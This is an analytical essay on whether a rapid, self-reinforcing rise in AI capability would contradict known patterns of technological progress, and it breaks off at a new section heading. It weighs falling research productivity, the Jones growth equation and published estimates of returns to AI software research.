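# Does a rapid rise in AI capability contradict the known patterns of technological progress?

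## What the scenario claims and what would count as a contradiction

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems take over some or all of AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Small parts of this loop already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) lists AI systems that found better training algorithms, designed a faster way to multiply matrices and helped write the code of new AI systems. Sceptics argue that a full explosion would contradict well-measured patterns in the history of technology: research yields less per researcher as a field matures, rich economies grow at a steady pace, and most technologies improve along smooth curves. Defenders answer that none of those patterns comes from a technology that could do the research needed to improve itself. Whether the scenario contradicts the patterns depends on exactly what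 it claims and on what conditions the patterns required, and both are often left vague.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

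Good's definition guarantees the first step, from the machine to a better machine, but not the size of later steps. If each generation's gain over its parent were half the parent's own gain, the gains would shrink toward zero and add up to a finite total. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's word "unquestionably" for this reason, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some slow-growing input holds back the loop.

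In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reframed the question as one about a rate of return, which he illustrated with the first nuclear reactor. In Enrico Fermi's pile of 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction would have died down if that number had been below 1, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But the example illustrates that the growth of a feedback loop depends on both the gain per cycle and the time each cycle takes.

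### Four claims under one name

In its weakest sense, "rapid capability gain" can mean a one-time speed-up. Automation multiplies the pace of AI progress by some factor, say three, and the pace then stays at that level. Every three years of progress at the old pace would then take one year.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim: the pace keeps rising although human labour and computing hardware do not grow. Cunningham and colleagues give an exact condition for it in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. The quantity that grows is algorithmic efficiency, which goes up as AI developers need less computing to reach a given level of performance. Suppose it rises by one percent. If new improvements then arrive more than one percent faster, the growth rate itself climbs. If they arrive exactly one percent faster,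 growth is exponential, and if less, growth slows down. The response has two parts, so the condition is

a + b × c > 1

where *a* is the direct effect of existing methods on the discovery of new ones, *b* is the effect of AI capability on discovery, and *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability. With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 the sum is 0.8. AI is then helping AI research, the feedback is perfectly real, and progress with fixed labour and hardware still loses speed. Raise *b* to 1.4 and the sum is 1.1, which is enough.

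The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, and some parts have limited room for improvement. For example, software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only get twice as good. In a looser kind of acceleration, hardware grows too, because richer AI companies buy more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an economic model of linked research sectors, includes both this economic loop and the technological one. Someone can expect the two loops together to produce acceleration without claiming that software alone would.

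In the mathematical extreme, called finite-time blow-up, capability reaches infinity by a definite date. The standard equation is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability, t is time and k is a constant. Growth is exponential when p = 1 and hyperbolic when p is above 1, which means the curve goes vertical at a fixed moment. Some forecasts have this shape. One is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad (2024) describes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, but after 17.9 months the level is already a thousand times what it was at the start, and the curve goes vertical at month 18.

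In that family of equations, everything that grows faster than an exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date, which is probably why people conflate the two claims. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), for example, A outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date. The more important reason to separate the claims is what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He retells a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next one. The waits are two years, one year, half a year and so on. They add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than a month (an illustrative figure), the waits stop shrinking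 after five doublings, a little under four years in. Speed then never becomes infinite, and in this version its growth also stops accelerating and stays at one doubling a month, or about four-thousandfold a year.

So an objection that rules out the blow-up can leave nearly all of people's worries unanswered. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the literal infinity. Modellers use the hyperbola to describe part of the growth and expect it to fail before it reaches infinity, much as biologists use an exponential for the early growth of a population. He also thinks that acceleration without blow-up is the default once a model includes the discrete steps of the loop, because each loop can bring a bigger gain than the last even if every loop takes the same time.

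A sudden jump off the trend, or discontinuity, is a claim about a single step. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that the step equals. If a benchmark score had been rising by ten points a year and one new system added fifty, that would be a five-year jump, whatever the slope did afterwards. An acceleration can run its whole course without one, as a smooth curve that gets steeper. (Thorstad uses "discontinuity" for something else, a break in human history after which our fate depends on artificial agents. That could happen with no jump in any measured series.)

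Individual scenarios combine these claims in different ways. In the one that Yudkowsky calls typical, a breakthrough or a large increase in computing power sets off a series of self-improvements that does not level off, and superintelligence might follow in years or in seconds. Evidence against a transition within seconds does not count against one that takes years. The hypothesis Thorstad argues against is also fairly demanding, since he takes it to require growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that even with a doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Someone who argues only for a threefold speed-up can agree with most of what he says.

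### Patterns and the conditions behind them

A regularity here means a pattern that recurs in past data, together with the conditions that held at the time. In the 1970s, economists learned that those conditions matter. The Phillips curve, a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, came from years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed gave that up to push unemployment lower, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas made the general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, that a relation between observed quantities can fail once the behaviour that produces it changes, so a forecast needs a model of that behaviour.

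The conditions behind an accelerating trend can also end. World population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that it will level out at around 11 billion by 2100, and uses the example to argue against people who extrapolate AI progress. As with any other trend, anyone who extrapolates an accelerating one needs to explain why its conditions will last.

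A past pattern can bear on a claim in three ways. It contradicts the claim when the mechanism behind the pattern still operates in the new case and rules out the claimed outcome. For example, training a model or building a chip takes some minimum amount of time, which rules out finite-time blow-up. Such clear contradictions are rare and mostly apply to extreme versions of the scenario.

More often, the mechanism still operates but only makes the claimed rise harder to achieve, so the pattern lowers the claim's probability. For example, if research productivity is falling and each further improvement takes more research than the last, AI systems have to add research effort faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad intends his reasons for doubt to give the singularity hypothesis a low starting probability and put the burden of argument on its advocates. He says explicitly that they do not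 make the hypothesis physically impossible.

A pattern may also neither support nor contradict the scenario, because the scenario depends on a condition that never held in the data. Yudkowsky notes that essentially constant human brains have carried out all technological progress in known history. Researchers got better tools, more colleagues and more knowledge, but nobody could enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Even an excellent record of that progress would contain no cases of researchers improving their own minds.

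Whether a rapid rise in AI capability contradicts past patterns of progress depends as much on the kind of rise claimed as on the patterns. A long record of smooth trends is evidence against a sudden jump, but much weaker evidence against a smooth acceleration.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of comparison

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog in late 2008, and their underlying disagreement was about how to decide whether the conditions still hold. The exchange was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

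Hanson wanted to judge the scenario by past cases. Psychologists call this the outside view, and experiments support it. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining the errands in detail. Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement do occur but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The closest real attempt he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. These tools had not made the team radically productive, even at making tools, when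 Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

Hanson accepted that change could be rapid, but doubted that a small team or a single AI would get far ahead of everyone else. His preferred comparison was with the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, from which he inferred a next growth mode in which the economy doubles every week to month.

Yudkowsky's answer was in effect the Lucas critique. The speed at which computer chips improve depends on the engineers who improve them, so if the engineers themselves ran on faster and faster chips, we would have no reason to expect the old rate to continue. He thought Engelbart failed because output turned back into input too slowly. He also complained that everyone who takes the outside view chooses a different set of past cases, or reference class. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement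 of computer chips, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of 0%. Each of them thought the choice obvious. Yudkowsky took their disagreement as a sign that the new case is too different from all the old ones.

The complaint is a good one, but a similar one applies to causal models. Hanson replied that inventing new mechanisms and abstractions is far too easy, and that people should show they work on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He claimed only that people can take causal models apart and check the pieces.

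There is somewhat more evidence to check now than there was in 2008, and not all of it favours the side that asked for causal models. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score. On their calibration, acceleration would sustain itself if one extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. They acknowledge that both numbers are extremely uncertain. Still, data could settle whether the productivity gain reaches the threshold, but probably not whether AI resembles farming.

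### What a perfect record is worth

A small calculation shows how much hangs on the judgement about conditions. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose a pattern has held in 20 out of 20 fields. Laplace's rule of succession assumes at the start that every underlying success rate is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, the pattern has a 21/22 chance of holding in the next field and a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%, of failing.

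But the rule assumes that the next field is the same sort of thing as the other twenty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it lies outside the pattern's conditions, and that an exception would then be 50% likely. The total is

0.5 × 1/22 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27

The probability of an exception has risen from under 5% to about 27%, and 25 of those 27 points come from the possibility that the record does not apply. Extending the record to 200 fields out of 200 only lowers the total to about 25%. With the original 20 fields, reducing the chance of being outside the conditions from 50% to 10% lowers it to 9%. If that chance stays at 50% but an exception outside the conditions is only 10% likely, the total is about 7%. Two people who agree on every data point and make no arithmetical mistakes can therefore reach very different probabilities if they guess differently about these two numbers.

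The lack of precedent is, by itself, weaker evidence than either side tends to suppose. Makrehchi (2025) writes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, "History offers no examples of true singularities", and observes that past upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, were all absorbed into new institutions. But none of these technologies could do the research that produced its own successor. If an explosion requires that ability, history would contain no explosions whether or not one is possible, so their absence is not evidence either way. It does count a little against versions of the scenario in which explosions start easily, since one might then have expected Engelbart's team, or some other group of toolmakers, to get further than it did.

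The scenario's novelty is not evidence for it either. A case too new to be judged by past failures is also too new to be judged by past successes. Hanson recalled that people had also said the old rules did not apply to the dotcom economy. Novelty can remove a reason for doubt, but a reason for belief has to come from measurements of the loop itself or from partial precedents such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength within hours.

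## Falling research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often start from research productivity, which is a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers once kept a technology growing at 10% a year and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy, and found steep falls nearly everywhere.

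Growth equals research productivity times the effective number of researchers, so they calculate research productivity by dividing growth by that number. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a college graduate, so money spent on laboratory equipment counts as the researchers it could have hired.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a well-known case of falling research productivity. Chip density grew at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

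Yields of the major US crops rose by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them rose sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the years of life gained as deaths from a disease fell. For heart disease and various cancers, research productivity fell by factors between 1.2 and 25.3. It also fell among publicly traded firms. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) that extends the finding beyond the United States.

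### Why growth fades when the workforce is fixed

Charles Jones had proposed an explanation in 1995. An earlier model by the economist Paul Romer implied that more researchers would bring faster growth, but the number of researchers had climbed for decades and US growth had not. Jones's equation, in its general form, is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

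The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers, because some of them pursue the same discoveries. The exponent β describes how past progress affects further progress. If β is zero, a team of fixed size can improve the technology by the same percentage every year, as in Romer's model. If β is positive, that percentage shrinks as the technology advances, and in this sense ideas get harder to find.

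Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

With L fixed, the top of the fraction stays put while the bottom rises. Suppose β is 1 and the technology starts out growing at 8% a year. Once A has doubled, growth is 4%, and after another doubling it is 2%. The technology never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. To hold growth at 8%, L^λ has to double whenever A does, so the workforce must keep growing too. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the workforce. With λ at 0.5, β at 1 and 4% more researchers every year, it settles at 2% a year. (The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which economists have also tried to estimate for AI software.)

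The chip figures allow a rough estimate of β. One doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings in 43 years, and an eighteenfold fall in research productivity is a little over four halvings. If researchers do not duplicate each other's work, β is therefore about 4 divided by 21, or 0.2. Duplication would lower β and λ in the same proportion, so their ratio would not change.

Bloom and colleagues also ran a more cautious calculation that assumes research wages grow one percentage point a year faster. This makes the rise in research effort, and so the fall in productivity, somewhat smaller. The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research effort.

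| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −2.3% to −5.1% | 2.6 to 5.7 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | +2.3% to −2.4% | −1.7 to 1.8 |
| Publicly traded firms, by sales | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |

Cotton is a partial exception, since its research productivity rose on one of the two counts. Research productivity fell at similar yearly rates in chips and corn, but β is roughly twenty to thirty times larger for corn. Chip makers achieved about 21 doublings while corn breeders achieved less than one, so each unit of progress in chips used up far fewer of the easy ideas. Moore's law is the famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but its β is the smallest in the table apart from that one count for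 cotton.

### Bushels, transistors and percentages

Some critics think the finding partly results from measuring progress in percentages. An OECD account of the dispute illustrates this with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year. If yields had started at a hypothetical 100 bushels an acre, the first year's gain would be 1.5%. After 28 years the yield would be 142 bushels, and the same gain would be less than 1.1%. Measured in percentages, research productivity would have fallen by almost 30%, although the same amount of research still added as many bushels. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of percentages as the benchmark for "harder".

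For chips, whether research productivity fell or rose depends on how an idea is defined. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate that between 1971 and 2014 it fell 18-fold if an idea is whatever adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose 64,197-fold if an idea adds a fixed number.

Both numbers describe the same history, and the Jones equation is consistent with both. When β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips, a researcher's yearly contribution shrinks as a percentage but grows in absolute terms. If β is exactly 1, the absolute contribution is constant, as in the corn example, and if β is above 1, it shrinks too. The argument over whether ideas are "harder to find" is therefore partly about wording. Percentages are the natural unit for an intelligence explosion, because acceleration means that the growth rate rises.

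Guzey and colleagues make a stronger objection, that Bloom and colleagues measure progress inconsistently. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life for medicine because, they argue, life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Crop yields also rose in a straight line, yet they used percentages for those. For medicine, percentage growth in life expectancy would have shown research productivity falling by a factor of 1.9, while a logarithmic relation between ideas and life expectancy would have shown it rising by a factor of 1.2. If economists choose for each field the unit in which progress looks steady, they will find falling productivity wherever the number of researchers went up.

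This does real damage to comparisons between fields. It does less to the individual cases. If yields rose by about the same number of bushels each year while the research aimed at them rose at least sixfold, then bushels per researcher fell as well, whatever one thinks of percentages. (The OECD example avoids this because it counts agricultural research as a whole, which hardly grew.)

Guzey and colleagues also doubt that case studies can answer the general question. An economist a century or two ago could have studied mechanical gears, electromechanical relays or vacuum tubes and found diminishing returns in each, without learning that transistors were coming. Nicholas Bloom more or less agrees, telling the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. This is a reason to study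 the whole economy, which includes those new fields. AI research has also used more than one approach, so a forecast for a single technique could easily be too pessimistic about the field.

### Ideas that do not turn into growth

The whole-economy figure has its own problem because it infers ideas from the economic growth they are supposed to produce. An article in Asterisk magazine gives the example of a farm laboratory that produces better and better seeds, which farmers never buy. Yields stagnate, and an economist who looks only at yields and research budgets will conclude that the laboratory has run out of ideas.

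Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure the two steps separately. They matched US patents to Census records for all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per researcher fell among publicly traded firms, as earlier economists had found, but patents per dollar of research rose across all firms. When a given firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% towards the end.

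To check whether patents had become trivial, Fort and colleagues counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. According to Asterisk, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's stock of patents went with 1.2 extra points of growth in sales per worker in the late 1970s, and with 3.7 points between 2012 and 2017.

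Asterisk blames markets. Productive firms no longer win market share from unproductive ones as readily as they did, so good ideas spread less. The magazine lists market power, regulation and poor financing as possible reasons, without claiming to know which is right.

This argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because Fort and colleagues define research productivity differently. They divide the number of new patents by research spending, while Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate by the number of researchers. As in the corn example, a constant number of new patents per dollar means that the stock of patents rises in a straight line and its growth rate falls. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents do not guarantee a higher growth rate of patents, though they add that the growth rate of the US patent stock did rise over the period. They also concede that some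 ideas are never patented, and that these could be both more important and harder to find.

So β may well be lower than the whole-economy figure of 2.5, but the patents do not show that it is zero. The market explanation also hardly applies to chips, where progress is measured by counting transistors. If the economy-wide slowdown does come from the marketplace, the case for an explosion in AI capability is slightly stronger, because much of the slowdown arises at a step that the feedback loop could skip. A company that finds a better training method can use it in its own research without first winning market share.

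### Thorstad against Chalmers and Bostrom

Falling research productivity is one of the philosopher David Thorstad's main reasons for doubting the singularity hypothesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are harder to catch because the easy ones are taken first. Besides Moore's law, he cites drug development, where the number of drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%.

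He first argues against the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed a "proportionality thesis" in 2010, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is right, each generation of AI can improve on the previous one by as much as that one improved on its own predecessor, and the improvements never shrink. As evidence, Chalmers says that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, but this was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

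Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had found the easy ideas. Sceptics can grant that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also thinks that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Thorstad is surely right that the example cannot support a claim about what always happens.

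In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that the rate at which an AI's intelligence changes equals the design effort applied to it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). An intelligence explosion follows if effort is high while difficulty stays low. Bostrom gave several reasons why difficulty might stay low. For instance, if the first human-level AI were an emulation of a human brain, programmers could quickly simplify it to run faster. An AI could also gain a great deal by absorbing a huge body of text, such as the Library of Congress.

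Thorstad finds these stories plausible but over-interpreted. They describe a new technology that, like most, still has easy improvements to make, but they give no reason to expect those improvements to last through many orders of magnitude. Bostrom himself conceded that work on emulations might soon run into diminishing returns. Thorstad thinks defenders owe "many excellent reasons" for their growth claims, and a few suggestive scenarios do not meet that standard.

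That seems fair against the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, in which growth continues until machines surpass people as far as people surpass mice. It is less clear that his argument should rely so heavily on falling research productivity. He considers whether AI systems doing research would escape the problem, and answers that fishing-out "is a feature of problems, not agents". He grants the objection only "a sliver of truth", because people take longer and longer to learn what their predecessors knew and machines would not. But he also explains in a footnote that diminishing productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems can supply. In terms of the Jones equation, he has argued that β is positive, but whether growth slows also depends on L.

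### Chollet's linear science

In a 2012 blog post, *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued more broadly that science advances linearly even though the resources devoted to it grow explosively. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold in 50 years. Yet physics, he wrote, did not advance 50 times further between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous half-century, and may have advanced slightly less. He added that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while the available algorithms had become only a few times better.

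He illustrated the reason with a simulation of a new field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each uses 100 points of effort on the discoveries that give the most impact. On average, the first researcher collects 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet then modelled an AI that rewrites itself. In his model, each discovery speeds up the search for the next but matters less than the one before by a constant factor. If that factor is two, the contributions are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which never add up to more than 2. The total speed-up is therefore limited while the value of each new discovery keeps shrinking, so the AI's rate of progress falls towards zero. If its computing resources grow exponentially, it can make linear progress.

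The conclusion follows from the assumption of a constant factor, which guarantees that only a finite amount of improvement exists. In the Jones equation, by contrast, technology can still rise without limit if β is positive. The simulation doesn't clearly support the assumption either. Its figures fall by 61%, from 801 to 310, and then by 21%, from 310 to 246, whereas a constant factor would give the same percentage each time. Chollet acknowledged that he had no data, told readers to take the model as something from "a random blog", and allowed that progress could be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries were available. Even if there is a ceiling, one far above human ability would leave plenty of room for the outcomes that worry people.

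Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly also depends on how progress is measured. On a logarithmic scale, Moore's law is a straight line that took exponentially growing effort to maintain. If our sense of how much a field has advanced tracks the logarithm of what it can do, then Chollet and Bloom are describing much the same thing, and "linear" progress is compatible with a millionfold increase in transistors.

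### Fields that could not hire their own output

The main reply to all these arguments is that the data come from fields whose output did not add researchers. A better corn plant cannot breed corn, and a denser chip could not take a job as a chip engineer. In each field the workforce grew because companies and governments hired more people, and a company that doubled the density of its chips did not thereby double its research staff. (In preindustrial economies, better technology did feed more people and so produced more potential inventors, but the series that Bloom and colleagues use start much later.)

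In an intelligence explosion, research effort L rises because A does. If a developer halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same hardware can run twice as many. Growth can then speed up even as research productivity falls, as long as effort grows faster than difficulty. This requirement is Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, *a* + *b* × *c* > 1, with 1 − β in place of *a*.

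The estimates of β indicate how much research effort would be enough. With no duplication of effort, each doubling of a technology cuts research productivity by a factor of 2^β. At the chip value of 0.2, that factor is about 1.15, so 15% more research effort per doubling would keep growth steady, and any more would accelerate it. At the whole-economy value of 2.5, the factor is 5.7, so research effort would have to rise nearly sixfold per doubling. Running twice as many copies of an AI would fall far short of that. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with acceleration at the chip value but practically rules it out at the whole-economy value.

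The low chip figure is a poor forecast for AI because β depends on what one measures, and that figure measures transistors rather than research. Thorstad notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. If most of the extra computing brought little extra ability, useful research might not rise by even 15% per doubling.

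Technology has also fed back into research in a weak form all along. Chollet noted that the computing power available to scientists grew exponentially for half a century, but he saw no acceleration in what they discovered. That is some evidence against the idea that any feedback from technology to research is enough to speed up discovery. But those computers still needed scientists to decide what to do with them.

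## Returns to research in AI software

An AI system that could do everything an AI researcher does would take over AI research. Every gain in algorithmic efficiency would then add to the research workforce, and progress would speed up or slow down depending on whether that workforce grew faster than the problems got harder.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a toy model to illustrate both outcomes. The model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18. The two researchers need three months for the first of these doublings, and the resulting four researchers need four and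 a half months for the second. Progress never stops, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time. Two researchers write three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the versions differ in whether the work needed for a doubling grows by more or less than the workforce, which doubles each time.

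### Putting AI researchers into the Jones equation

The Jones equation, dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β), turns this into a general condition. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C the amount of computing hardware, which stays fixed. In suitable units, the number of AI researchers is

L = C · A

Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

AI researchers add λ to the exponent on A, which was 1 − β with a fixed human workforce. Growth speeds up if the total is above 1, which requires λ to be larger than β, or

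r = λ/β > 1

The model therefore already includes diminishing returns, as β. Thorstad's fishing pond and the data from Bloom and colleagues are evidence that β is positive, which people who expect an acceleration also assume. The dispute is about whether β is larger than λ.

Economists can estimate r before AI does any research, because r is also the number of times a technology doubles each time human research effort doubles. Bloom and colleagues assume that no work is duplicated, and their figures imply an r of about 5 for chip density and 0.4 for the US economy.

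The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and λ affects how sharply. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 0.5 and r = 1.26, β is about 0.4 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, then take about 7.4 times as long as the first. If r is 0.83 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer, and ten take about 14 times as long as the first.

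An observer would struggle to tell these two cases apart at the start. If the first doubling takes a month, the first three take 2.8 months in the accelerating case and 3.2 months in the slowing one. By the time the slowing process finishes its tenth doubling, the accelerating one has completed almost 49 and would reach infinity in about two weeks. In practice, the minimum time needed to train a new system would have limited the acceleration well before then.

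Progress can also be fast for a while with r below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, researchers duplicate none of each other's work and the first doubling takes a month. The first five doublings then take 300 days and make the software about 30 times as capable, counting better abilities as an equivalent number of extra copies. Forethought very tentatively compares this with a current year of AI progress from hardware and software combined, though the example starts with systems that can already do AI research by themselves.

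### Estimates from 0.8 to 4

Much of the evidence on r for software comes from Epoch AI, which compared how fast algorithms became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew. Its best data are for computer vision, where the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up with a more detailed simulation, adjusts the vision estimate to fit a future in which AI does all the research. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates r for efficiency alone and adds a separate condition on how fast the share of research tasks that AI can do must grow.

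| What improves | Central r | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given | Epoch AI's comparison of efficiency with research effort |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 | not given | same |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | same |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given | same |
| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | not given | same |
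| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 | not given | Forethought: median yearly gain divided by growth in programmers and graduates |
| AI software, hardware growing | none | 1–4 | Forethought: judgement from the rows above |
| AI software, hardware fixed | none | 0.5–2 | Forethought: the same, lowered for lack of new computing |
| AI software at full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought: adjusted vision estimate |
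| AI training methods | 1.0 | not given | Cunningham and colleagues: growth in efficiency divided by growth in research inputs |
| Efficiency of AI researchers | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli: growth in efficiency divided by growth in research inputs |

Most of the central values are above 1, but all but one of the ranges extend below it. The estimates in the table are also not all independent, since Forethought's ranges for AI software depend heavily on the vision estimate.

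The estimate that r is about 4 for algorithms in general is especially weak. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of US programming jobs rose about twelvefold and the number of computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold, or very roughly 7% a year. Dividing the 28% growth in efficiency by this 7% gives 4. But most programmers never try to invent a faster algorithm, and if the number who do grew faster than the number who don't, the true r is lower. Forethought advises taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

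The route from the vision estimate of 1.4 to a forecast of 1.2 is worth following, because the final number depends on several guesses along the way:

- A developer can use more efficient training to make a more capable model. Forethought guesses that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers twice, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8.
- Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, raise it to 4.
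- With no growth in the computing available for experiments, it falls to 3.
- Each new scale of hardware has offered researchers some easy discoveries, and fixed hardware would not. This lowers r to 1.7.
- As software improves, it probably becomes more like other mature fields. By 2030, r is down to 1.2.

These adjustments nearly cancel out, which makes the result look more robust than it is. For the step that doubles r, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought settled on 2. With a factor of 1.7 and everything else unchanged, the final r would be 1.02. A factor of 1.5 would lower it to 0.9 and turn the forecast acceleration into a slowdown.

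### Why the inputs and outputs are hard to count

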